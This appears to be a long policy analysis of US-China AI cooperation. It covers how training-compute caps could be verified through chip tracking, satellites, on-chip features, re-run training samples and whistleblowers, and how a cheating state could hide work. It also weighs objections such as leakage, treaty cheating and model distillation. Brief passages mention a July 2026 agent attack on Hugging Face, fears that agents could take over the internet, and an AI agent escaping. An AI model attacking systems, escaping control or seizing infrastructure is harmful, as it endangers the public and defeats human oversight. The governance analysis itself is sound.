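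Research on better algorithms is harder to detect than any of these and is more like biological weapons. The 1972 convention banning those weapons does not provide for inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme for years after signing it, partly in institutes that appeared to be doing civilian work.

The condition that AI most lacks may be a shared picture of the harm. The closest equivalent to the ozone hole so far is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and Amodei cited it as one of his two main reasons for wanting to slow down. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet. But nobody was hurt and the financial damage was small, and two months later Trump was still attacking efforts to constrain AI.

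## Could each side check that the other is complying?

The United States and China could probably learn to check each other's largest training runs within a few years, but neither can today. Small secret runs would be much harder to find, and better training methods keep reducing the number of chips a developer needs. A cap on training compute would need a verification system that nobody has built, though a promise to send warnings needs little checking.

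### Why a large training run is hard to hide

An advanced AI chip can do about 10^15 operations a second. Chips spend some of their time waiting for data, so a training run might achieve 40% of that speed. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, one chip would then do about 3.5 × 10^21 operations. Bengio and colleagues think the largest training runs have already passed 10^26 operations. A run of that size would need about 29,000 chips for 100 days.

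At 2025 prices those chips would cost about $900 million. They would use roughly 29 megawatts (MW) of electricity, as much as 90,000 British homes, and need a building with heavy cooling equipment. Only a few companies can make them. Three firms produce the fast memory and Taiwan's TSMC dominates the final packaging, so inspectors could count new chips at a handful of factories (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026, *How to Catch a GPU*). Chips are easier to track than the other ingredients of AI, data and algorithms, which fit on a hard drive.

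To check a rival's compliance, a government has to know where the rival's chips are, whether the rival is honest about how it uses them, and whether that use obeys the rules. Baker, Kulp and colleagues stress in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that a verification system is only as strong as its weakest part, because a cheat will look for that part. Perfect monitoring of every declared data centre would achieve little if the rival had a large hidden one.

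An early survey, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), grouped ten methods by how much access they need. The table covers the main methods researchers discuss now.

| Method | What it could detect | Secrets it could expose | Does it exist today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and sales records | Chips missing from declared sites | Customers and stocks | Partly, for export controls |
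| Satellite and power data | Large undeclared data centres | Location and size | Yes |
| Inspectors on site | Missing chips, broken seals, extra cables | Layout and equipment | For nuclear sites, not for AI |
| Features inside chips | Which programs ran | The model itself, if someone hacks the chip | Basic versions, not secure enough |
| Devices beside chips | Traffic or power use that doesn't fit the declared work | The model itself, if the device leaks | Parts of it |
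| Re-running samples | False accounts of training | Model, data and code, unless both sides protect the computers | In research only |
| Whistleblowers | Anything an employee knows about | Whatever the employee reveals | In some national laws |

### Finding the chips

A count would start with factory and sales records. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data in which researchers used public information to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace many of the rest, but that would still leave about a million chips with no known owner, enough for more than 30 training runs of the size above. Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Epoch AI had traced only 15% of the chips to specific data centres, though it had looked only for large ones.

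Some chips go missing because they are smuggled. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes trade data suggesting that $3 billion worth of chips reached China illegally through Malaysia. At the 2025 price of an H100, that would be nearly 100,000.

A chip could also report its own location. A computer at a known place sends it a signal and times the reply. No signal can travel more than about 300 km in a thousandth of a second, so a chip that answers within two thousandths must be within about 300 km. The Chip Security Act, which Congress may include in this year's defence bill, would require checks on the location of advanced American chips abroad. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the idea "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But representatives of Nvidia, which belongs to the association, privately told Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, that "of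 course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed the remark. It already sells customers a tool to monitor their chips across several data centres, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

The bill has weaknesses as a model for a treaty. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that the version a House committee passed in March makes inspections optional and calls them "periodic", when they should be random so that nobody can move chips out before the inspectors arrive. The bill also covers only exports, while a treaty would have to include Huawei's chips and the chips inside the United States. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) estimates that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the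 United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, so Washington would have far more to declare. Still, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) suggests that within about a year governments could start checking where exported chips are, who uses them and for what, and could later use the same methods for an international agreement.

Satellites can look for undeclared data centres without the government's permission. A site with 10,000 H100 chips uses about 10 MW and has large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test in which a computer program found every data centre above 10 MW in a set of satellite images but missed all four below it. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s looks like a hotel's, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. Electricity records are also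 limited, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines use power steadily day and night, as data centres do.

A government that disguised a site could hide a larger one. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that others could not rule out a hidden site with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s, though larger sites would be harder to conceal. Their 10 MW limit rests on a single public study, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

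### Checking what the chips are doing

Without special tools, inspectors can learn almost nothing about a computer's calculations by looking at it, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. They can still count chips, examine seals and check that no undeclared cables leave the building. They would also see whatever else is on the site, so Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, advise governments not to put AI data centres beside secret military equipment.

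Features built into the chips could show much more. "Secure boot" lets a chip start only with approved software, which could then keep a signed log of the chip's work. "Confidential computing" lets two parties run a program they have both approved on their data without revealing anything to each other except the result. Some Nvidia chips already offer this, and AISI has used the technique to run confidential safety tests with Anthropic. But Baker and colleagues expect that a skilled attacker could defeat the current versions.

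Trust is an even bigger obstacle. Nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so Beijing could not be sure that a monitoring feature in an American chip did nothing else. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that there were any. Americans would be just as suspicious of a Huawei chip. A feature that could also switch chips off would be even harder to accept, because a rival might use it in a crisis.

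Devices placed beside the chips avoid part of this problem. They can be much simpler than an AI chip, so the two countries could jointly build them using older manufacturing equipment and take samples apart to inspect them. Harack and colleagues think a focused effort might produce and install them in as little as several months, whereas new features inside chips would take years to reach enough data centres. They admit that the cost and difficulty of doing this on a large scale are unknown.

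One such device would record the traffic between chips, or between a data centre and the outside world. It would send the other country only a digital fingerprint, a short string of characters calculated from the data, because the traffic itself could give away the model. Changing one word of the data changes the fingerprint, but nobody can work backwards from the fingerprint to the data. If inspectors later asked to see the data and the developer gave them a false version, its fingerprint would not match. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes placing the device on a data centre's main link to the internet, where it would not help to find undeclared chips.

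Inspectors could then re-run samples of the declared work. During training, the developer would save copies of the model at regular intervals, along with the data and code used between them. Inspectors would pick some intervals at random, repeat the training from the saved copy at the start of each, and check whether the result matched the next saved copy. If the developer had divided a run into 1,000 intervals and misreported 50, inspectors who re-ran 60 at random would have about a 95% chance of picking at least one false interval, using only 6% of the original computing.

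Inspectors might pick a false interval to check and still not recognise it as false. The same program can give slightly different results on different chips because of rounding, so inspectors must allow for small differences, and a cheat might hide something within them. According to Baker and colleagues, detecting code and data designed to fool such checks is an unsolved problem.

The re-runs would also reveal the developer's most valuable secrets unless they took place somewhere secure. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the parties would build and guard together. No such centre exists, but under the proposal the developer's data and the inspectors' tests would go in, and little more than a verdict would come out.

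The declared work must also add up to what the chips could have done. If power meters showed that the 29,000 chips had been busy for all 100 days but the developer could account for only 7 × 10^25 operations, 3 × 10^25 would be missing, which is three times the amount at which the EU presumes systemic risk. This accounting is difficult at the largest sites. Judging by Epoch AI's estimates, Colossus 2 has the computing power of more than a million H100s. A 5% measurement error there could hide the work of more than 50,000 H100s, enough for the whole example run.

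### Employees who speak up

A secret project needs engineers, and any of them might report it. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes one of the simplest methods to introduce, because they need no new technology and can expose any type of violation. They suggest adding staff interviews and ordinary spying. California already protects employees of the largest AI developers who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities. A treaty would also have to let employees report to a foreign or international inspector.

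Relying on whistleblowers would work less well in a country where reporting a violation could count as leaking state secrets. A Chinese engineer would risk prison, and so might an American working on a classified project. A treaty could try to protect them by limiting reports to violations and keeping them confidential, but a government intent on cheating would choose loyal staff and watch them closely. A project with 20 people is also much less likely to leak than one with 2,000, so whistleblowers, like satellites, are least useful for detecting small projects.

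### The same ability on fewer chips

The figure of 29,000 chips in the example holds for only one point in time. At the threefold yearly improvement that MIRI's treaty drafters cite, the same ability would need about 3,200 chips two years later. They would use about 3 MW, well below the level at which satellite detection is reliable.

Threefold a year may be too low an estimate. *The Price of Progress* (2025) derives about that rate from the falling price of running open models, which is not quite the same as the compute needed to train them. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites an estimate of about sixfold a year for training modern models. At that rate, the example run would need only about 800 chips after two years.

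Higher estimates exist but are less reliable. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found a median of about tenfold, with individual results from twofold to 400-fold, and its researchers call the method "quite unreliable". MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets its figure by weighting some ability levels more than others, and its median is 16-fold. It also measures how quickly developers reach a level that others have already reached, which is easier than getting there first.

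| Yearly improvement | Chips after one year | Chips after two years | Power after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 9,600 | 3,200 | 3 MW |
| 6-fold | 4,800 | 800 | 0.8 MW |
| 10-fold | 2,900 | 290 | 0.3 MW |
| 60-fold | 480 | 8 | 0.008 MW |

The differences matter for verification because at threefold a secret developer would still need a small data centre, while at 60-fold a single server would be enough. At sixfold, the example run would need fewer than 10,000 chips after about seven months. Faster chips would further reduce the number of chips needed.

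Some evidence suggests that small projects benefit less from better algorithms. An earlier study estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5-fold a year. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, could explain less than a 100-fold gain at small scales, or at most about 1.5-fold a year. Many of the improvements helped mainly in large training runs. This is reassuring about a few hidden chips, but less so about a hidden cluster of 800, which would have been large for most of that period.

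A treaty could lower its limit as methods improved, but a lower limit is harder to check. Koopmanschap and Barten compare proposals that would ban training above limits from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. A cheat could break the lowest limit in 100 days with about 290 chips. Breaking the highest in the same time would take about 290,000 of the same chips, and that many would be very hard to hide. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that limits would eventually have to fall so far that small, unmonitored clusters could break them.

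Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement could withhold a particular ability from everyone forever. They think verification should focus on the newest and most capable models, so that governments can understand a new ability and prepare defences before it spreads. Those models will probably remain detectable for some time, because the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year.

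### What a limit on training would miss

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses compute as a stand-in for danger because researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to define a safe model directly. It is an imperfect stand-in, since a cautious developer and a reckless one could use the same amount of compute.

A developer could also spread its chips across distant sites. Ten sites with 2,900 chips each would have enough for the example run, but each would use less than 3 MW. Training this way used to be impractical because the chips had to exchange so much data. Newer methods need less, and Harack and colleagues assume, to be cautious, that it will become only slightly less efficient than training at one site. Inspectors would then have to look for the connections between sites as well as the buildings.

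A power meter might not detect reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, because most of the computing goes into the model's attempts at tasks, which look much like serving customers. This stage can also take few chips if someone has already trained the underlying model. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that it had turned an existing model into its reasoning model R1 with 512 chips, at a cost of about $294,000. A limit that counted only the first stage would not cover this. MIRI's draft treaty has a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for later training, but most of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set no such figure.

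Research can be done on an even smaller scale. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes how a government could develop a forbidden method on a small secret cluster and then use it for a large run in a monitored data centre. Inspectors could check the code there for undeclared methods, but not if the large run was secret too.

Inspectors cannot recall an open-weight model once it is released, and people can keep running or retraining it on a few chips. At most, governments could monitor the large data centres needed to run thousands of copies at once.

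### Which agreements need the most checking?

Governments can match their promises to what they can check. In the table, the judgments on sharing knowledge, pooling resources, data centres and weapons come from Harack and colleagues. Those on the other agreements are inferred from the methods above.

| Agreement | What has to be checked | Possible today? |
|---|---|---|
| Warning of incidents | Whether the reported incident is real | Mostly, from the recipient's own evidence |
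| Sharing knowledge of risks | Whether it is accurate and the recipient won't misuse it | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk |
| A joint laboratory | How members use the shared resources | Yes |
| Testing before release | Whether the tested model is the released one | Yes for open models, harder for closed ones |
| A cap on training compute | Every large data centre, and whether others exist | No, but possibly after five years of serious work |
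| A ban on some AI research | What small teams do on small computers | No |
| Detailed rules for AI weapons | Software inside secret equipment | Hardly |

Warnings need the least checking because the recipient has its own evidence. A promise to report every serious incident is harder to check, because a country can break it by saying nothing, and others can't tell from its silence whether there was an accident. Warnings also avoid the argument over chips. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), Washington kept export controls out of the discussion when it proposed the system in September. Export controls would be hard to keep out of a discussion about tracking every advanced chip.

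Testing before release is easier to check for open models than for closed ones. Anyone can calculate the fingerprint of the published weights and compare it with that of the model the testers examined. With a closed model, customers see only the answers, and the company could replace the model without telling them.

A cap on compute would need almost every method at once. It would also need an agreed way to handle doubtful results, because otherwise a faulty meter could end the treaty. A fall in power use, for example, might mean that a developer had moved chips to a secret site or that a cooling pump had broken. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for an explanation, then a focused investigation, and only later stricter checks or a temporary shutdown.

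The nuclear test ban of 1963 did not cover underground tests, because small ones were hard to tell from earthquakes and the parties could not agree on how to check. The United States wanted about seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, but the Soviet Union offered no more than three. Both countries went on testing underground for decades. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* suggests that people designing limits on AI learn from this episode. A similar AI agreement might cover only the very largest data centres.

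Some of the preparation has begun outside government. A joint study by Chinese and Western researchers, published in November 2026 in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), calls for research on methods that both sides can trust. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants Washington to use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures. The two governments could begin by testing a traffic recorder on old chips and a harmless model, and inviting each other's experts to try to cheat it. Neither would have to reveal a valuable secret or accept any limit on its companies.

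## What are the objections to cooperating with China, and how strong are they?

Western critics fear that China would learn secrets, break its promises or use talks to gain time. Chinese officials suspect that Washington wants China's help with safety while it holds Chinese industry back. Each side has evidence for some of its concerns. But most of the objections apply only to certain kinds of cooperation, and few are strong objections to a hotline for sending warnings.

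### Safety research can leak useful secrets

Work that makes a model safer can also make it more capable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to give more of the kind they prefer, which makes the model both better behaved and a better product. Opponents of scientific ties with China fear giving away advantages like this. In September 2024, Republicans on two House committees reported that American defence and intelligence money had supported about 9,000 papers with co-authors in China.

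Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, looked for areas where this danger is smallest. They considered whether joint work would advance the most capable AI in general, help the rival in particular, expose other secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm. They judged two areas easier to share than the other two:

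| Area | Example | Judgment | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Proving how much compute a training run used | Easier | It mostly confirms what a developer has already claimed |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | Easier | It puts existing knowledge in writing, and nobody needs access to a model |
| Infrastructure | A shared computer cluster | Harder | The same computers could train a dangerous model, and a partner could plant a back door |
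| Evaluations | Measuring how well a model hacks | Harder | Methods that bring out a model's full ability can help a rival improve its own |

Methods used to evaluate AI models can also make them more capable. For example, telling a language model to "think step by step" helps testers find out the most it can do, but it also improves the answers, and developers have since built the instruction into some products. A test with a numerical score can also give someone who wants a dangerous model a target to aim for. Tests for false or biased content carry much less risk than tests of hacking ability.

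Even the easier areas have dangers. Inspectors might notice weaknesses in a data centre's security. A partner that helped design a verification tool could hide a flaw in it and later use the flaw to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws. They ranked the areas by reasoned judgment, without measuring any leaks or comparing the benefits of each area.

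Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which are locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapons. American and Chinese scientists also already write AI safety papers together, and in 2017 China overtook Britain as the largest source of foreign co-authors on American ones. The leakage objection is therefore a good reason to keep hacking tests and unreleased models out of joint projects, but it is a poor reason to refuse to agree on a definition of an AI incident.

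### China might sign and cheat

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons and then secretly expanded its own programme into the largest in history. Much of the work went on at Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made vaccines and medicines. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected the truth, but the scale of the programme became clear only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk deaths.

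Liz Truss, the former British prime minister, expects no better of China on AI. China's record gives her some support. In September 2015 Xi and President Obama agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking to help its companies. The security company FireEye did find fewer Chinese break-ins, but the decline had begun a year before the deal. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. A secret AI project could be even harder to find than a secret germ laboratory, because it might need only a few hundred chips.

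However, the Soviet Union behaved differently when others could see what it was doing. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, it destroyed more than 1,800 of them while American inspectors watched. It broke a 1972 treaty on missile defence by building a radar near Krasnoyarsk, but American satellites spotted the radar in 1983. After years of denials, the Soviet government admitted the violation and agreed to take the radar down.

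The strength of this objection also depends on what the honest side gives up. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, three years before the ban, partly because it had nuclear ones. Soviet cheating put Americans in danger, but the treaty had not made the United States give up a weapon it wanted to keep. A cap on training compute would make it give up something it values highly, so the Soviet case is a very strong argument against a cap that nobody can verify. It is a weak argument against an incident channel, because a country that receives no warning is no worse off than it would be without the channel.

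### Chinese companies are accused of copying American models

The fullest version of the American accusation is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory from the National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA, America's cyber defence agency. The agencies allege that since at least late 2024, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have sent millions of requests to American models and used the answers to train their own. They also allege that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

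American developers restrict access from China, so the companies allegedly used resellers called "transfer stations", which made the requests hard to trace. The NSA, CISA and FBI believe this copying is the core of the companies' strategy and that the Chinese government "likely" knew about it. They also call DeepSeek's training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the cost of acquiring the data.

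Some details of the advisory are doubtful, which weakens parts of its case but does not disprove the rest. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release that model until September 2025. Its list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI published for anyone to use. DeepSeek said in 2025 that it had not deliberately trained R1 on OpenAI's answers, though it had used web pages that contained AI-written text.

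China's Commerce Ministry called U.S. accusations against Chinese AI companies groundless and without legal basis, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry said that distillation is a common and neutral technique, that some American companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models, and that Washington wants a monopoly of computing power and data. It offered "constructive and professional discussions" but threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies.

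The ministry is right that distillation is common, and the American agencies also accept that it can be legitimate. But the ministry's comparison with American companies leaves out whether the developer has given permission. DeepSeek's licence for R1 expressly allows others to distil it, whereas the big American developers forbid rivals to train on the outputs of their closed models. Whether breaking those terms is theft or only a breach of contract is a legal question that neither government can settle with a public statement.

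Spying is a more clear-cut problem. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI trade secrets to benefit China. This is a good reason not to give Chinese experts unrestricted access to American laboratories. But neither Ding nor the six companies needed a safety agreement to get what they wanted, and ending the talks would not close any fraudulent accounts. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American advisory firm, told Lim and Kok that later rounds of the US-China dialogue could discuss distillation.

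### Talks might slow only one side

ABC News reported that President Trump has repeatedly said that the country that leads in AI "wins", and that regulation could let China overtake the United States. Even Dario Amodei, who wants cooperation, thinks a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the world. A democracy may also find it harder to cheat. If Washington ordered a pause during negotiations, reporters and employees would probably expose an American company that ignored it, while a Chinese company might keep working unnoticed.

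Something like this happened during the nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961. While diplomats negotiated a permanent ban in Geneva, the Soviet Union secretly prepared a new series of tests, then exploded more than 40 bombs in about two months, including the largest ever. The United States was less prepared and did not resume testing in the atmosphere until April 1962.

Unlike the moratorium, the current talks impose no limits. American companies can train and release models while officials discuss what a warning should contain. Manoj Harjani, the Singapore researcher, expected the proposed alert system to change little about the competition, because companies on both sides would keep pressing for an advantage. That will disappoint anyone who hopes the talks will slow the race, but it also answers the fear that they will slow only America. The objection becomes serious if negotiators move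 on to a pause. Its strength would then depend on how large the American lead was, how quickly each side could detect cheating, and whether American companies had stayed ready to resume.

### Does cooperation endorse censorship and surveillance?

At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice-President Vance warned other governments that partnering with authoritarian regimes on technology "never pays off in the long term". China's policing in Xinjiang gives critics good reason for concern. The authorities there have detained large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims, and Human Rights Watch found in 2019 that police used a data system that could flag people for using too much electricity. If Western ministers sign a declaration on "safe" AI with the Chinese government, Beijing can present its methods as internationally respectable.

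Technical standards could do more lasting damage. The Financial Times reported in 2019 that Chinese companies were proposing standards for facial recognition at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency whose standards many developing countries adopt. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that countries use standards to promote their own interests, but they think China rarely misuses the process.

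Western governments faced a similar objection over the Helsinki Accords of 1975. Ronald Reagan, soon to run for president, opposed the agreement, and other critics said it accepted Soviet control of eastern Europe. But Soviet bloc governments had also promised in the accords to respect human rights, and dissidents in Moscow and Prague spent years citing those promises against them. An agreement with a repressive state can therefore help that state's critics, although an AI agreement would do so only if it included human rights promises.

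A narrow agreement avoids most of this objection. Britain could warn China that an AI agent had escaped without endorsing censorship, and could condemn the treatment of Uyghurs on the same day. The objection is much stronger against joint work on facial recognition or a common standard for what chatbots may say.

### What former American officials hope to learn

Some former officials think that talking to China serves America's security interests even if the talks produce no agreement. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, who said that dialogue gives the United States "visibility into where China is going" with AI, including its successes and failures. She added that a country that refused to talk would find it harder to understand China's vulnerabilities,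 "much less how to exploit it".

This is a good answer to Americans who regard dialogue as a favour to Beijing. It may be less welcome to Chinese officials, who could reasonably wonder whether a question about their safety tests was meant to find a weakness. American officials have the same worry about Chinese questions. Both sides can reduce the risk by agreeing on subjects in advance and starting with incidents that are already public.

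### Why Beijing suspects containment

Chinese officials have their own grievances, the first of which is the restrictions on chip sales. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The Netherlands and Japan restricted their own equipment sales the next year. The Biden administration said it wanted to keep the technology from China's armed forces and surveillance agencies. But a few weeks before the American rules were issued, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said that in some technologies the United States must "maintain as large of a lead as possible". Washington has since changed the rules several times. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a powerful chip but not its newest, in return for a quarter of the revenue.

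A proposal to slow down can therefore look to Beijing like an attempt to make the American lead permanent. Lim and Kok note that China objects to measures that could restrict its ability to catch up. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026 but also wanted to keep the chip controls, the state newspaper Global Times called his essay a "Cold War playbook", according to ABC News. China made a similar complaint about the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it considered discriminatory because the treaty let some countries keep their weapons while forbidding others to get them. It did not join until 1992, almost 28 years after it became a nuclear power.

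The best American reply is that containment and cooperation have coexisted before. From 1949 the United States and its allies jointly restricted sales of advanced technology to the communist countries, and those controls were still in force when Washington and Moscow signed their main arms control treaties. China can likewise accept a warning about a runaway AI agent from a country that won't sell it chips. The reply is less convincing for a cap on compute, because such an agreement would count and limit the chips themselves. Beijing is unlikely to accept a cap unless Washington offers concessions on its export controls in return.

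The second grievance is a supply-chain pact. On 15 November 2026, three days before the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration. The Hitavada's *Ahead of QUAD* (2026) lists the partners as Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The signatories agreed on a common framework for identifying sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure, and promised to protect them together. The South Korean news site iNews24 reported that Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden were expected to sign a week later.

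The declaration is part of Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain initiative. By mid-2026 the initiative had grown to 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. The State Department has said it is "not about isolating others", LatestLY reported. But Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of it, promised that "we will win the AI race" in a speech published by the Hudson Institute, a conservative Washington think tank. He introduced Pax Silica as the strategy for securing the supply chains for that race.

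China's state media took the pact as an attempt to shut the country out. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) calls the signatories an "exclusive small circle". The newspaper's longer commentary, *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026), argues that AI depends on programmers, factories and customers in many countries, so excluding China would raise everyone's costs. It also cites an Associated Press report that American export controls had sped up the growth of Chinese chipmakers. That may be true, but China still has far less computing power than the United States. The commentary also plays down the pact by quoting a January analysis that Pax Silica had no way of putting its principles into practice. This argument is weaker, because the November declaration was meant to fix that problem and the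 signatories plan to set up working groups.

Beijing also suspects Washington of making other countries choose sides. In August a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry about a reported American plan to tell partners in a related AI initiative that they could not also belong to "duplicative" ones. A spokesman replied that all countries have the right to choose their partners, according to Xinhua's *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI* (2026). In September the ministry criticised "exclusive groupings" when asked about an American pilot project in Panama to check the origin of cargo for AI infrastructure, according to Xinhua's *Exclusive groupings, geopolitical calculations not conducive to technological development* (2026).

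America's partners have a good reason to want suppliers outside China. China refines most of the world's rare earths, metals that many electronic products need, and in 2025 it restricted exports of several of them during its trade dispute with Washington. Protecting supply chains from such pressure is a different aim from stopping the growth of China's AI industry, but the same measures can serve both. The pact did not end the talks, since Xi still met Trump in Shenzhen. But because Britain signed it, Beijing is less likely to accept Burnham's claim to be an "honest broker".

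China can also object that it is not in the international network of testing institutes. If the members write the standards and later ask Chinese companies to meet them, Beijing can fairly say that it had no part in writing them. The members' best reply is that hacking tests are too sensitive to share. The leakage study suggests a compromise in which China would help write general testing principles and incident definitions without joining the hacking tests.

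### What would cheating cost?

The table sorts forms of cooperation roughly from the least to the most costly if the other side cheats.

| Form of cooperation | How a partner could cheat | What the honest side could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Incident warnings | Say nothing, or describe an attack as an accident | Little, if it checks messages against its own evidence |
| Common definitions and testing principles | Ignore them at home | Time, and some control over how others use its name |
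| Joint research on verification | Hide a flaw in the equipment | Little at first, but a great deal if a treaty came to rely on the equipment |
| A shared laboratory or computers | Divert them to secret work, or plant a back door | Money, research and perhaps control of the system |
| Joint tests of hacking or weapons skills | Use the methods to build a better weapon | Knowledge that it can't take back |
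| A pause or a cap on compute | Go on training in secret | Months of progress, and possibly a lasting military advantage |

The losses in the first two rows are small enough for governments to accept without much trust. In the last two rows, a single deception could do lasting harm, so each side would need good evidence of the other's conduct before cooperating. Joint research on verification could help provide that evidence.

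China would face these risks as well. If it gave inspectors a full list of its AI chips so that they could verify a cap, the United States could use the list to trace smuggled chips and tighten its export controls without breaking the agreement. A treaty would therefore have to set out what each side may do with the information it receives, and China would want some way to check that those rules were followed.
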